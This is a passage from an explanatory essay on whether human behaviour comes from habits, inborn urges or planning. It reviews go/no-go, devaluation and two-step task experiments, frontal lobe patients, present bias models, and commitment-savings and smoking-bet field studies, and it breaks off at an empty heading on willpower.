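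The model also explains why holding still to win is so hard to learn. As a player gets better at it, the pattern leads to money more often, which strengthens the urge to press. Suppose someone has held still perfectly for a long time, so that holding still and the pattern are both worth 0.8. Pressing is worth only 0.2, but with p at 0.8 its weight is 0.84, which is more than the 0.8 for holding still, so the player is about to start making mistakes.

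The model fitted people's choices better than versions that left out the effect of the cue, including one that let players care more about losses than wins, or the reverse. However, the players had to learn the rules during the game, and only 26 of the 47 clearly learned all four conditions, so many of their errors may have come from ignorance. The experiment shows that cues bias people's choices, but it is weaker evidence that people act against what they know to be best. Guitart-Masip and colleagues report that expecting punishment still interfered with pressing in earlier versions of the game, where players already knew the task and it stayed the same.

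### How stable and how innate the bias is

Some of the cue's apparent pull may be a bias in learning. People might more readily credit a reward to something they did than to something they didn't do. *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases* describes a version of a task that separates the two explanations by giving players two keys to press. A cue that makes people want to act should make them more likely to press either key, while biased learning should favour the key that brought the reward. Jennifer Swart and others (2017) used the same approach and found evidence of both effects.

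The bias also depends on the task. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* describes an experiment in which people sometimes had to stop one response and make another. Reward and punishment had very similar effects on how well they did this, which counts against a fixed link between reward and action. But they saw no cue at the start of each round that signalled both what to do and what they might win or lose. A Pavlovian response needs a cue, so this experiment may have left out the cause of the bias.

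Other experiments suggest that the bias can change. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* replaced the abstract patterns with happy or angry faces, and the interference became smaller. *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* links a region at the front of the brain to how much the bias affects people trying to avoid electric shocks. These results are compatible with the mixture view, since an inborn reaction can be stronger in some circumstances than in others.

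Michael Moutoussis and others (2018) tested hundreds of teenagers and young adults on the go/no-go task and tested many of them again later. A person's bias in one test was a poor guide to their bias in the next. The bias was smaller in people with higher IQs, and it shrank as people got used to the task. The average person has the bias, but how much of it someone has on a given day doesn't seem to be a lasting feature of their character. This is a problem for anyone who wants to sort people into impulsive and controlled types.

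Hayley Dorfman and Samuel Gershman (2019) offer an explanation closer to the single-planner view. They found that people relied more on the Pavlovian response when they had less control over what happened. This makes sense if the response is a sensible first guess. When your actions seem to make no difference, you can learn little from them, so you may as well approach good things and keep still around bad ones. On this account, something in the mind judges how far to trust the built-in response, and it usually judges well. But people who play the go/no-go game do have control, and many still keep pressing when they should hold still.

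The go/no-go results do not show that the bias is innate. From infancy, people get most good things by reaching for them, so an adult who presses a key at the prospect of money may be following a habit formed in infancy. Chicks have had much less time to form habits, and newborn babies even less, but neither has been tested on the go/no-go game. A good test would be to train people for weeks in a setting where holding still brings rewards and acting brings losses. If the bias is only a habit, it should eventually reverse, even in new games. If it is inborn, people might learn to suppress it in the games they had practised, but it should return in new ones.

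## Experiments and brain injuries that separate habit from planning

The go/no-go game can't separate inborn reactions from habits. Researchers can test for habits more directly with the value test, in which they make a reward worthless and see whether the subject keeps working for it.

### Rats and food that made them sick

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic version of this test in 1981. Their rats received two kinds of food pellet, one for pressing a lever and the other for free. The experimenters then gave some rats injections that caused nausea after they ate the lever pellets, and gave the others the same injections after they ate the free pellets, so each rat came to dislike one kind. When the rats returned to the lever, those that disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less than those that disliked the free pellets.

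The rats received no pellets during this final test. If they had, a rat that only repeated previously rewarded actions could have pressed, tasted something disgusting, and slowly given up. Without pellets, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately to press less: that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were now disgusting. The comparison with the free pellets also rules out the possibility that nausea just made the rats less active.

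Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever cut back when the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. This is the classic evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

### Looking for habits in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, found the same change in humans. Hungry people pressed buttons to earn two snacks. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. When they returned to the buttons, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing as before.

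For years this was the only experiment in which more practice had produced habits in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) then reported five failed attempts to do the same in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the shock to one wrist |
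| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | Some coins began to cost points |
| Press a button for snacks (New York) | 64 | One or three days | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a button for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | One or three days | People ate their fill of one snack |

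People in the shock experiment cut their pedal-pressing by 74 per cent on the disconnected side and by only 2 per cent on the other. Longer training made no clear difference. The last two experiments copied Tricomi's as closely as possible. In New York, the three-day group had pressed more than 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900, but both adjusted equally well.

These failures do not show that people have no habits. People in all five experiments sometimes responded for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, as they would if they had formed habits. But they didn't do it more after more practice. Three days may also be too short to form a habit, since de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. Tricomi's volunteers lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what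 they were doing.

The test is also ambiguous, because a person who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or may just be planning badly. In earlier research that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who kept responding for worthless outcomes tended to know less about which action produced which outcome. There was no such link with how well they knew which response went with which picture. This pattern looks more like a problem with planning than an unusually strong habit. The reward may also still have value for the person. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that researchers who fail to make a reward worthless can mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

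The other standard test changes the causal link between action and reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test does not detect habits in people either. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports a more hopeful result. People played a game on their phones during their ordinary lives, and longer training made them less sensitive to a loss in the reward's value. Oddly, the people most engaged with the game, who had therefore practised most, were more likely to stay goal-directed.

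In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) suspected that people do form habits in the laboratory but correct them before anyone can see them. Their volunteers learned to press a different key for each of four pictures. Some practiced for 4,000 trials over four days and others for about 40 trials, according to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures, and people learned the new rule.

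In the test, people had to press a key at the last of four evenly spaced tones. The picture could appear at any point before the last tone, so the experimenters controlled how long each person had to prepare. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, people who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. With more time, they did no worse than people who had hardly practised. It seems the old response was ready first, and the correct one replaced it if there was time.

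Other researchers have repeated this result several times, but it may not apply to rewards that people have stopped wanting. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained 57 people for six days in a game in which a character called Sam contacted organisations by phone or bicycle. For about half of the players, two organisations then changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. With less than half a second to prepare, these players responded correctly about 64 per cent of the time for the organisations that had changed and 89 per cent for the others. With more than 1.1 seconds, they made the old response much less often.

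The other players learned that Sam was bored with one of the rewards, such as seeing nature, and that they should stop responding to the organisations that provided it. Even at the shortest notice, they held back 83 per cent of the time, and longer notice made no clear difference. Adjusted for their general reluctance to press at short notice, their performance improved slightly with more time, but far less than the other group's. Players who were worse at remembering which organisation led to which reward also tended to make more mistakes, which again suggests faulty planning.

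Hardwick's result is therefore good evidence that practice makes a response come to mind quickly, but weaker evidence that habits make people pursue things they don't want. The professor who walks to a closed entrance has far longer than 600 milliseconds to remember the renovation. If habit explains his mistake, he must not be thinking about the door at all. Laboratory experiments rarely allow this, because researchers ask participants to pay attention.

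### A game with two steps

Another way to separate planning from repetition is to find situations where the two lead to opposite choices. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the two-step task. A player first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. On the screen that appears, the player chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

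Suppose that action 1 leads to screen X 70 per cent of the time, and action 2 leads to screen Y 70 per cent of the time. For simplicity, let each screen have a single value, and let every value start at 0.5. A player chooses action 1, lands on Y by chance, and wins. If the player raises Y's value halfway towards the reward of 1, Y is now worth 0.75.

A planner works out where each action is likely to lead:

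action 1 = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575,

action 2 = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

The planner should therefore switch to action 2 because it is the better way to reach Y, even though it has never won anything. Someone who repeats what worked raises the value of action 1 itself to 0.75 and leaves action 2 at 0.5, so they choose action 1 again.

Daw and colleagues allowed for players who do some of each. If w is the weight on planning, then

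value of an action = w × its planning value + (1 − w) × its repetition value.

In the example, action 1 is worth 0.75 − 0.175w and action 2 is worth 0.5 + 0.175w, so action 2 is worth more only if w is above about 0.71. Real players don't always choose the action worth more, so the researchers assume only that they are more likely to choose it.

The two strategies disagree only after an unusual transition:

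| What happened after the first choice | Planning favours | Repetition favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeating it | Repeating it |
| Usual screen, no win | Switching | Switching |
| Unusual screen, win | Switching | Repeating it |
| Unusual screen, no win | Repeating it | Switching |

Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each. On average, they were more likely to repeat their first choice after winning, as expected if people simply repeat what was rewarded. But the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, which is evidence of planning. Seven people clearly showed both patterns. The typical weight on planning was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. At the typical weight, the player in the example values action 1 at 0.68 and action 2 at 0.57, and will probably repeat a choice that won by luck.

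Many later experiments had similar results. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* cites nearly twenty studies of human choice and reports that in much of this work a mixture explained people's decisions better than either strategy alone. The weight varies. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with alcohol use disorder had an average weight of 0.63, and those with severe problems planned about as much in the game as those with mild ones. That result makes it harder to explain addiction by a general weakness in planning.

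### Whether the players understood the game

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised the most serious challenge to these findings in 2020. They suspected that many players had been planning all along, but with a mistaken idea of how the game worked. They rewrote the instructions as a story. In one version, players flew on magic carpets to mountains where genies might give them gold, and the wind sometimes blew a carpet to the wrong mountain. When the story gave players a clear reason for the unusual transitions, their choices were almost wholly model-based.

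A planner who misunderstands the task can easily look like a mixture of habit and planning. For example, a player might think that an unusual transition is a glitch and learn nothing from what happens after it. She would repeat her choice if she won after the usual screen and switch if she didn't, but after an unusual screen, winning would not affect her next choice. On average, winning would make her more likely to repeat her choice, which looks like a habit of repeating rewarded actions. The effect would occur only after the usual screen, which looks like planning. The standard analysis would therefore classify her as partly model-free, though she never repeated an action just because it was rewarded.

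Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with mistakes of this kind and got the same misleading results. They also found signs that real players misunderstood the game. Some seemed to care about details that made no difference, such as which side of the screen a symbol appeared on.

Planning also earned players little extra in the original task, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that later researchers created a new version for this reason. A sensible planner might therefore have saved the effort, like Stigler and Becker's shopper.

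Some evidence for model-free repetition survives these objections. People might plan whole sequences, such as "left, then right", and repeat a sequence that won. This could look model-free even though they had planned the sequence. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports two experiments designed to distinguish the two, and concludes that people use both model-free learning and planned sequences. But a figure such as 39 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of human behaviour that comes from planning, because it depends heavily on the rules of one game and on how well someone explained them.

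### How the brain might choose between them

If people have both a planner and a set of habits, something has to settle which of them controls behavior, a process researchers call arbitration. Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty (2014) proposed that the brain tracks how reliable each method has been. A planner is unreliable if it keeps mispredicting what comes next, and a model-free learner is unreliable if it keeps mispredicting reward. They scanned people's brains during a game in which the results of actions were only sometimes predictable. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, correlated with these estimates of reliability.

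A much simpler rule than theirs shows the idea:

w = reliability of planning / (reliability of planning + reliability of repetition).

If planning has a reliability of 0.9 and repetition 0.3, w is 0.75, just enough for the player in our example to switch to action 2. If the screens then become harder to predict and the reliability of planning falls to 0.5, w drops to about 0.63 and the player repeats action 1.

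People may also plan more when planning is worth more. In 2017 Wouter Kool and colleagues told players before some rounds of a game that the rewards would be worth five times as much. In a version of the game where planning increased earnings, people planned more in those rounds. This fits Boureau and colleagues' halfway position, in which people choose how much effort to put into a decision.

The evidence is mixed on whether stress pushes people towards habit, as researchers have often expected because planning is more demanding. De Wit and colleagues mention an experiment in which stress made people adjust less well when an outcome lost its value. But *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, a 2025 experiment on acute stress, found no shift towards habit. The researchers taught people one set of responses, trained a competing habit, and then told them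 that points no longer counted, so that nobody would keep up the habit to win.

### Habits that ignore reward

All of this assumes that habits are scores that rise and fall with reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig (2019) suggest in *Habits without values* that habits ignore reward altogether and just grow stronger with repetition. For the action a person takes,

new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength),

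while the strength of the alternatives shrinks towards zero. Suppose that the habit of opening the fridge has a strength of 0.5, that α is 0.1, and that the cheese has gone mouldy. After seven visits the strength has risen to 0.76. A model-free score would have fallen by about half.

This theory explains why a habit can persist after it stops being useful, and it fits some results that are hard to explain if habits are model-free. Daw's players tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had won. De Wit and colleagues also describe three studies in which people's model-free learning in the two-step task was unrelated to how well they adjusted when an outcome lost its value. In the phone experiment, people who showed more model-free learning even tended to be more goal-directed, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

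If Miller and his colleagues are right, we may learn little about habits in the ordinary sense from the two-step task. Habit also has a more modest role in their theory. Something else, such as planning or a drive, has to make a person do a thing the first few times, and habit then leads them to repeat whatever they did.

### Habits that choose goals

Habit and planning can also work together. Kool (2018) gives the example of someone who checks the traffic every day before leaving work. The checking is a habit, but it helps them plan a route, and finding a radio station with a traffic report also takes some planning.

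Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris (2015) tested whether people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. In their game, several different actions led to the same coloured screen. Sometimes a player chose an action that usually led to a blue screen, but landed on a different screen and won there. The next round offered new actions, one of which also usually led to blue. Players were more likely to choose that action than if they had not won.

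Neither habit nor planning alone explains this. The players can't be repeating the action that won, because it is no longer available. A planner would not head for blue, since the money came from another screen. The players seem to have reinforced the goal of reaching blue and then planned a new way to get there.

This is a small effect in an artificial game, but it matters for the argument about the fridge. If a drive or a habit can set the goal, clever planning does not show that the person thought carefully about what to aim for. Someone may find an ingenious way to get to an open shop at midnight and still be unable to say why they wanted a snack. This example also brings back the difficulty with Hume's version, since a single planner would get to the shop in the same way.

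### Patients with damaged frontal lobes

In the 1980s the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used whatever objects were in front of them. If he put a jug and a glass within reach, a patient might pour some water and drink it. One patient who was already wearing glasses put a second pair on over them, and then a third. Lhermitte also took a patient to see a flat. When the man came to a bedroom where the bedcovers were turned back, he undressed and got into bed.

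The patients may have thought the doctor wanted them to use the objects, and some gave this as their reason. Tim Shallice and others (1989) tested this explanation by leaving objects on a table while a patient worked on unrelated tests. The patient still picked them up and used them, although nobody had drawn his attention to them.

People learn to use jugs, so these patients were not returning to instinct. Donald Norman and Shallice had proposed that familiar objects and places constantly trigger learned routines, and that a supervisory system intervenes when those routines would cause mistakes. On this account, a healthy person who sees the jug also has some tendency to pour but suppresses it. The injury would then expose habits much as time pressure did in Hardwick's experiment.

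In 1991 Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe injuries whose problem was harder to see. They had normal or high IQs and did well on many other tests, but their daily lives were badly disorganised. The researchers sent them to a shopping street to buy a few ordinary things, find out facts such as the coldest place in Britain the day before, and be at a certain spot at a certain time. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little as possible.

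Each errand was easy on its own, but the patients worked inefficiently, broke rules and left errands undone more often than healthy people did. They had similar trouble indoors when given six easy tasks and too little time to finish them all. The sensible approach was to do some of each, but the patients divided their time badly.

These patients are good evidence that intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, is not enough for strategic reasoning. In an IQ test, a person gets one clear problem at a time and is told when to start. Errands require someone to keep several aims in mind, decide when to leave one for another, and remember to keep a promise at half past two without a reminder. But the patients provide little evidence about urges, because hunger or fear did not cause their failures. They may have simply lost track of what they meant to do.

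### What a dissociation can prove

When an injury damages one ability and spares another, psychologists call it a dissociation. The people Shallice and Burgess studied could reason well in a test but could not organise their errands. This may only mean that one task is more demanding than the other. A man with a weak heart may be able to walk but not run, though he uses the same legs and lungs for both. The comparison with healthy people helps, but it cannot fully rule this out, because almost any brain injury might affect errands first.

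A double dissociation is stronger evidence. One injury damages the first ability and spares the second, and a different injury does the reverse, so differences in difficulty can't easily explain both results. According to *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stay goal-directed even after long training, while rats with damage to its inner part form habits unusually early. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* describes a similar pair of results in the frontal cortex. Rats with damage to one region ignore a change in a reward's value even after little training, while rats with damage to a neighbouring region still respond to the change even after long training.

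These results support the view that at least two processes contribute to a rat's lever-pressing, and that each can continue without the other. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that habit is just less careful planning, because if it were, an injury that left planning intact should not prevent habits from forming.

Double dissociations don't show that the two processes are separate in a healthy brain. Computer models have produced them from a single network whose parts shared the same work unevenly. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) recorded activity in these two parts of the rat striatum and found that it became more similar with practice, rather than the habit region taking over. In people, Daw and colleagues found that a signal in the striatum that many researchers had linked to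 model-free learning alone also reflected planning, and did so more strongly in those who planned more in the game.

The human evidence is less complete. Lhermitte's patients show what can happen when control by goals fails and routines remain. The opposite case would be someone who plans normally but can't form habits. The closest well-known example comes from Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire (1996), who asked people to learn by trial and error which cards predicted rain. Patients with amnesia initially learned at a normal rate but remembered little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects the striatum, remembered the training but were slow to learn the predictions. These results separate gradual learning from memory for events, which is not quite the same as separating habit from planning. Later researchers have also argued that healthy people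 often solve the task with conscious strategies.

A dissociation also cannot show how often each process controls what healthy people do. Similarly, a mechanic cannot work out how often a car's owner brakes from the fact that the brakes and accelerator can fail separately.

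## Self-control in the laboratory and in daily life

People who expect to give in to temptation sometimes lock up or risk their own money to stop themselves, and this is some of the best evidence on how urges and plans conflict in healthy adults. A father saving for school fees may put the money in an account he can't withdraw from until June. A smoker may deposit money that she will lose if she is still smoking in six months.

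A single consistent planner would have no reason to lock the money up. If the father plans in January to spend it on school fees, and nothing changes, he will still want to in March, and the lock will make no difference. If something does change, such as his daughter needing medicine, the lock will keep him from using the money for that. Since the lock can only be useless or harmful, he should turn it down even if it is free. If he wants it anyway, he probably expects to make a choice later that he now thinks is wrong.

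He might also want to keep the money from a brother who often asks for loans, so researchers have to rule out reasons unrelated to self-control. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) raise a harder case. In their theory, a tempting option is unpleasant to have around even for someone who resists it. A woman who never eats the biscuits in her cupboard might still pay to get rid of them because resisting them is tiring, and her preferences could be consistent. Paying to remove an option is therefore evidence against a planner who cares only about what he ends up with, but not against every kind of single planner.

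### The planner, the doer and the present

In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that a person is like a firm with one planner and a series of doers. Each doer controls the person's actions for a short time and cares only about enjoying that time. The planner cares about the person's whole life but depends on the doers to act, as a firm's owner depends on employees. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending, which spoils some of the enjoyment, or can take the choice away, for example by paying into a pension that the doers can't withdraw from.

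This is close to the mixture view, but a doer differs slightly from a drive because it is short-sighted about everything. It would put off filling in a dull form as readily as it would eat a cake.

David Laibson (1997) made similar predictions without dividing the person in two. He used a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had written in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. If u₀ is what a person gets now, u₁ what they get in the next period, and so on, then

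value = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ represents ordinary discounting, which reduces value by the same percentage for each period of delay. The factor β represents present bias, which reduces the value of everything that isn't happening now. If β equals 1, there is no present bias.

Suppose that filling in a tax form takes an effort of 10 and brings a benefit of 12 some time later. Let β be 0.7, with no other discounting. A week ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the task is worth

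0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4,

and the person plans to do it. On the day, only the benefit is in the future, and the task is worth

0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6,

so they put it off. If they can do the form just as well tomorrow, they may plan every evening to do it the next day.

A fine can solve this. If the person has to pay a fine later for not doing the task, they will do it as long as the fine is larger than

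(effort − β × benefit) / β,

which here is 1.6 / 0.7, or about 2.3. Someone who knows that their β is 0.7 would gladly agree to a fine of 3, since they would never have to pay it. Economists call such a person sophisticated. A naive person believes that their β is 1, expects to do the form tomorrow, and sees no point in a fine.

Laibson's formula describes one person whose priorities change as rewards and costs get closer, without a second system. Present bias therefore does not show that an inborn drive is responsible, though it is a serious problem for Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable. The strength of the bias also depends on what people are choosing. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found more of it when students chose how much tedious computer work to do now or later (β of about 0.90) than when they chose between sums of money (about 0.97).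 The difference makes sense, since people don't usually enjoy money at the moment they receive it. Most of the students accepted a commitment to their earlier plan when it was free, but very few would pay even 25 cents for it.

### Locked savings and a bet on not smoking

In *The Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without steering towards them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered customers of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao a savings account that worked in a similar way. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, but customers could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Most of them also paid a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key.

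A year later, people who had received the offer had saved an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. This was about 80 per cent of their starting bank balance, but the estimate is imprecise. Half of those who opened an account never added to their first deposit. A bank employee had also visited another group of customers to encourage them to save in their ordinary accounts. The average difference in savings between this group and the people who received the offer could easily be due to chance, although those who received the offer were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

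Before making the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and later whether they would prefer 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were more impatient about the present than about the future, as present bias predicts, but about 20 per cent were more impatient about the future, so some of the answers must have been noise. Women with present-biased answers were more likely to open the account, which is harder to explain as noise because random answers would not predict who opens one. Men showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

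The account could also have helped a woman keep money from her husband or her relatives. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) avoided most of this problem by asking smokers to bet their own money that they would quit. Representatives of the same bank approached smokers in the street and offered some of them an account that paid no interest. After six months, customers took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

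Of the 781 smokers who got the offer, 83 (11 per cent) signed. They staked about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Those who signed were more likely than the others to say they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke (66 per cent against 51 per cent), so they seem to have already been planning around their cravings.

Giné and colleagues gave people a surprise test after a year, when no money depended on it. People who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent passed, depending on how one counts those who never took the test. This would be a large effect for such a cheap treatment, but the contract may not explain all of it. In the largest round of the experiment, 24 per cent of the signers who took the test passed, compared with 18 per cent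 of those who had turned the contract down and 14 per cent of the control group. Since nine people in ten turned it down, most of the overall difference came from people who had staked nothing. Their higher pass rate could be chance, or the offer itself may have made quitting seem more possible, as Giné and colleagues suggest.

The fact that anyone signed the contract matters more for the argument about a single planner than whether the contract worked, because a smoker who could quit whenever he judged it best would gain nothing by risking his money.

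### Commitments that hurt

Two thirds of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. Later experiments suggest that such failures are common. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2015) describes an experiment in another part of Mindanao, in which people were offered an account where they promised to make regular deposits and chose a penalty that the bank would give to charity if they stopped. About 27 per cent opened one, and 55 per cent of those broke their promise and paid the penalty, typically about a day's wages.

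Nearly everyone either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the whole plan. Bad luck, such as illness or lost work, could explain some of the dropouts, but if it were the main cause, people would have stopped at all sorts of times. John thinks many had chosen too small a penalty, and 80 per cent had picked the smallest one allowed. The account still raised average savings about four times as much as one that only restricted withdrawals, so it helped some people a great deal even though others lost money.

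Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-control and demand for preventive health*, found no such benefit. They worked with about 1,700 adults in rural Punjab, India, who had high blood pressure or were at high risk of it. Some were offered contracts that let them pay in advance for visits to a doctor, and some of these contracts returned part of the money at each visit. About 14 per cent bought a contract at full price, and up to 39 per cent bought one at a discount. Yet people offered a full-price contract were no more likely to see the doctor than people who weren't. Depending on the contract, between 62 and 77 per cent of buyers never went.

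Bai and colleagues explain this by saying that most people are partly naive, meaning that they know they have a problem but underestimate it. In their model, the average person has a β of 0.365 but believes it to be 0.795. With those figures, the person in the tax form example thinks a fine of 0.6 would be enough to make them do it, when it would actually take more than 15. They might agree to a fine of 1, fail to do the form anyway, and end up worse off than if they had never been offered the fine. Few real people will match both averages, but the example shows how someone with enough foresight to want a commitment can still underestimate how strong it needs to be.

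A more serious objection is that many people may agree to these contracts without thinking about self-control. Mariana Carrera and others (2022) offered members of an American gym contracts that would penalise them for going too little, and others that would penalise them for going too much. About half of the people who accepted the first kind also accepted the second, although hardly anyone can have wanted help with both. Those who accepted both may have been confused, or eager to please the researchers. The share of people who accept a commitment is therefore a poor measure of how many have trouble with self-control.

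Giving up money for a commitment is better evidence than ticking a box. Schilbach (2020), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India for three weeks and found that most were willing to forgo substantial payments for an incentive to stay sober. The drivers probably had much more to lose from a lapse than the students who wouldn't pay 25 cents. Neither half of the mixture view easily explains the drivers' choice on its own, because someone ruled by urges would take the money, and so would someone ruled by plans, who would simply not drink.

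### A week of desires

Commitment experiments deal with people's worst temptations. To study everyday desires, Wilhelm Hofmann and others (2012) gave 205 adults in Germany smartphones that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, people reported whether they had felt a desire in the last half hour, how much it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

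The participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, drink or sleep. A little under half of these conflicted at least somewhat with another goal. People tried to resist about 42 per cent of their desires and acted on about 48 per cent. They acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't try to resist and about 17 per cent of those they did.

So people gave in after trying to resist in about 7 per cent of cases (17 per cent of 42 per cent). This is perhaps the closest measure we have of how often people act on an urge against their plans in daily life, and it is low. Most desires don't conflict much with people's plans, and people don't act on most of the rest. But even rare lapses can matter, since a man who resists nine drinks and accepts the tenth may still wreck his evening.

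The true figure could be higher or lower. People can't report an urge that they acted on without noticing, such as reaching into a bag of crisps while reading. Someone who gave in might also prefer to say they never tried to resist. But some people who "gave in" may have thought again and decided the cake was worth it, which is what a single planner would do. The experiment also doesn't prove that resisting works, because people may choose to resist the desires that are weakest or easiest to put off.

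People most often failed to resist desires to use media, such as checking messages or watching television, and desires to work. These are not the most primitive desires. People don't inherit a drive to check email, but the desire may come from an inborn interest in other people, or it may be a habit, which a phone that keeps lighting up would trigger very often.

Hofmann and his colleagues also found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control reported fewer conflicts and put less effort into resisting. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) followed students through a term and found that those who met more temptations made less progress towards their goals, whereas how much they resisted made little difference. Perhaps people with good self-control plan ahead to avoid temptation, like the smokers who avoided certain places, and so rarely have to resist it.

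### One value signal or two

If urges and plans come from different systems, a brain scanner might show them competing. Samuel McClure, Laibson and others (2004) scanned 14 students while they chose between a smaller gift voucher soon and a larger one later. When one of the vouchers was available that day, a group of regions that respond strongly to reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active. Regions on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex were active whatever the delays, and were relatively more active when people chose the later voucher. The researchers concluded that one system values immediate rewards and another values rewards at any date, which would mean that β and δ each correspond to a system in the brain.

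Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) pointed to a simpler explanation. People value a reward more when they can have it today, so a region that tracks value in general would also be more active for immediate rewards. They tested this by always offering $20 now and varying only the alternative, a larger sum delayed by up to six months. They worked out from each person's choices how much that person valued each delayed sum. Activity in the regions supposedly responsible for impatience rose and fell with this value, in patient and impatient people alike. Activity in a system that responded only to immediate rewards would not have varied in this way, since the immediate reward never changed.

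They later found a problem with the idea of present bias itself, at least with money. In an experiment published in 2010, some choices offered no reward sooner than 60 days away. The participants were about as impatient for that earliest reward as for one they could have today. They seemed to favour whatever they could get soonest, but Laibson's formula predicts more patience when nothing is available now.

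Kable and Glimcher's scans are strong evidence against separate brain systems for immediate and delayed rewards, but not against the mixture view, because very different processes can feed into the same signal. Hunger, a remembered reward and a careful calculation might each add to the value of a sandwich before the brain compares it with a salad. The value signal also doesn't always determine the choice. Bernd Figner and others (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left outer prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but rated each reward about as attractive as before. That region apparently helps people act on what they value.

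A common signal would also fit Alexander's idea, drawn from remarks by Yudkowsky, that urges and plans compete on their records of past reward. Someone addicted to heroin would decide whether to spend his last dollar on the drug or on food for his child by the same process he uses to choose between two restaurants. On this account, willpower is not a separate faculty, and a person whose resolutions have tended to work out would find the next one easier to keep.

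The idea explains why neither side always wins, but it makes few predictions until someone specifies which past rewards count towards which plan. A smoker who has never quit has never been rewarded for quitting, yet some of the smokers in Mindanao did stop, perhaps by drawing on rewards for other plans they had kept. Alexander has also doubted whether urges and plans compete as equals. The urge to scratch an itch while meditating doesn't feel like one more option to consider, and being drunk or tired seems to weaken people's nobler motives more than their baser ones. It isn't obvious why alcohol would do this if rival plans differ only in their records of reward.

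### Willpower as a fuel

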